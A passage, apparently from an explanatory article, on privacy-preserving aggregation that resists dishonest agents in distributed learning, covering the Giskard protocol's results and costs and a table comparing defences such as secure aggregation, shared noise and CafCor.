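2. With a guess of 4, the total is 2, so the median is above 4.
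3. With a guess of 6, the total is again 2, so the median is above 6.
4. With a guess of 7, the total is 3, so the median is above 6 and at most 7.

Small, randomly chosen committees check that every hidden submission is a 0 or a 1, and add the submissions up. A dishonest agent can therefore change each total by at most one. The committees pass their totals up a tree, and the top committee adds noise before revealing the result. Individual submissions stay hidden throughout, and the noise makes them harder to infer from the revealed totals.

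Touat and colleagues proved that this works if fewer than a quarter of the agents are dishonest, the attacker chooses them before the committees form, and messages between honest agents arrive within a known time. The honest agents' numbers stay free of noise until after the count, so they are no harder to tell from false ones than usual.

In simulations with 11,850 agents, 24% of them dishonest, Giskard had the highest accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy setting. Under one of the strongest attacks, with ε = 100, Giskard's accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 16% when agents added their own noise before CafCor's filter was applied and 10% when a median replaced that filter. The simulations reproduced the effects of the filters and noise but did not run the cryptography.

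The cryptography is the main obstacle. With 1,000 agents, a tenth of them dishonest, Giskard would require the busiest agent to send and receive up to 392 gigabytes to find the median of a single parameter in ten steps, which takes nearly an hour at one gigabit per second. With a million agents, the maximum rises to 1.99 terabytes, about five times as much for a network 1,000 times larger. At that size, Giskard needs up to 722 times less communication per agent than its closest competitor. It scales well, but it still needs far too much communication for training a neural network.

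An error of three in a noisy total has the same effect as three more dishonest agents. That hardly matters among thousands of agents, but in a team of five controllers an error of one can reverse the answer.

Hiding the values also does not remove the median's weakness when honest agents differ. In a test without privacy noise, 25 of 100 agents were dishonest and about half of the agents had mostly images of one digit. Giskard's median reached only 18% accuracy under the same strong attack, while CafCor's filter reached 97%. Touat and colleagues think that filter would take too much computation to run on hidden values. Traffic controllers at very different junctions would therefore have to choose between CafCor's filter, which suits their data, and Giskard's median, which can run on hidden values.

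### What each defence covers

The table compares the main defences against outside eavesdroppers, curious members and Byzantine agents. None of these defences stops an observer from learning from an agent's visible behaviour, or stops a dishonest agent from taking harmful actions.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encrypted and signed messages** | Eavesdroppers reading messages, and outsiders altering them unnoticed | Curious members, Byzantine agents and blocked messages | Managing keys |
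| **Secure aggregation** | Curious members reading individual messages | Colluders who compare totals, agents with one neighbour, and false values | Cryptography, and many links per agent |
| **Independent noise** | Eavesdroppers and curious members learning much about any one record | False values, which become harder to spot | The largest loss of accuracy |
| **Shared noise that cancels (Decor)** | The same, with accuracy close to that of a trusted server | False values, and collusion by all of an agent's neighbours | A secret for each link, and a graph that stays connected if one agent leaves |
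| **Discarding extreme values** | Byzantine agents sending extreme values | Eavesdroppers, curious members and small lies | A dense graph, and the loss of unusual honest values |
| **Comparing relayed copies** | A limited number of altered messages | Byzantine agents, and curious members, who see more than before | Extra links and relayed traffic |
| **Shared noise with a filter (CafCor)** | A curious server, and a minority of Byzantine agents | A server that breaks the protocol | A server, and a secret for every pair of agents |
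| **Counting hidden values (Giskard)** | Eavesdroppers, curious members, and Byzantine agents if they make up less than a quarter of the team | Strong attacks when honest agents' data differ widely | Hundreds of gigabytes per parameter, and a large team |
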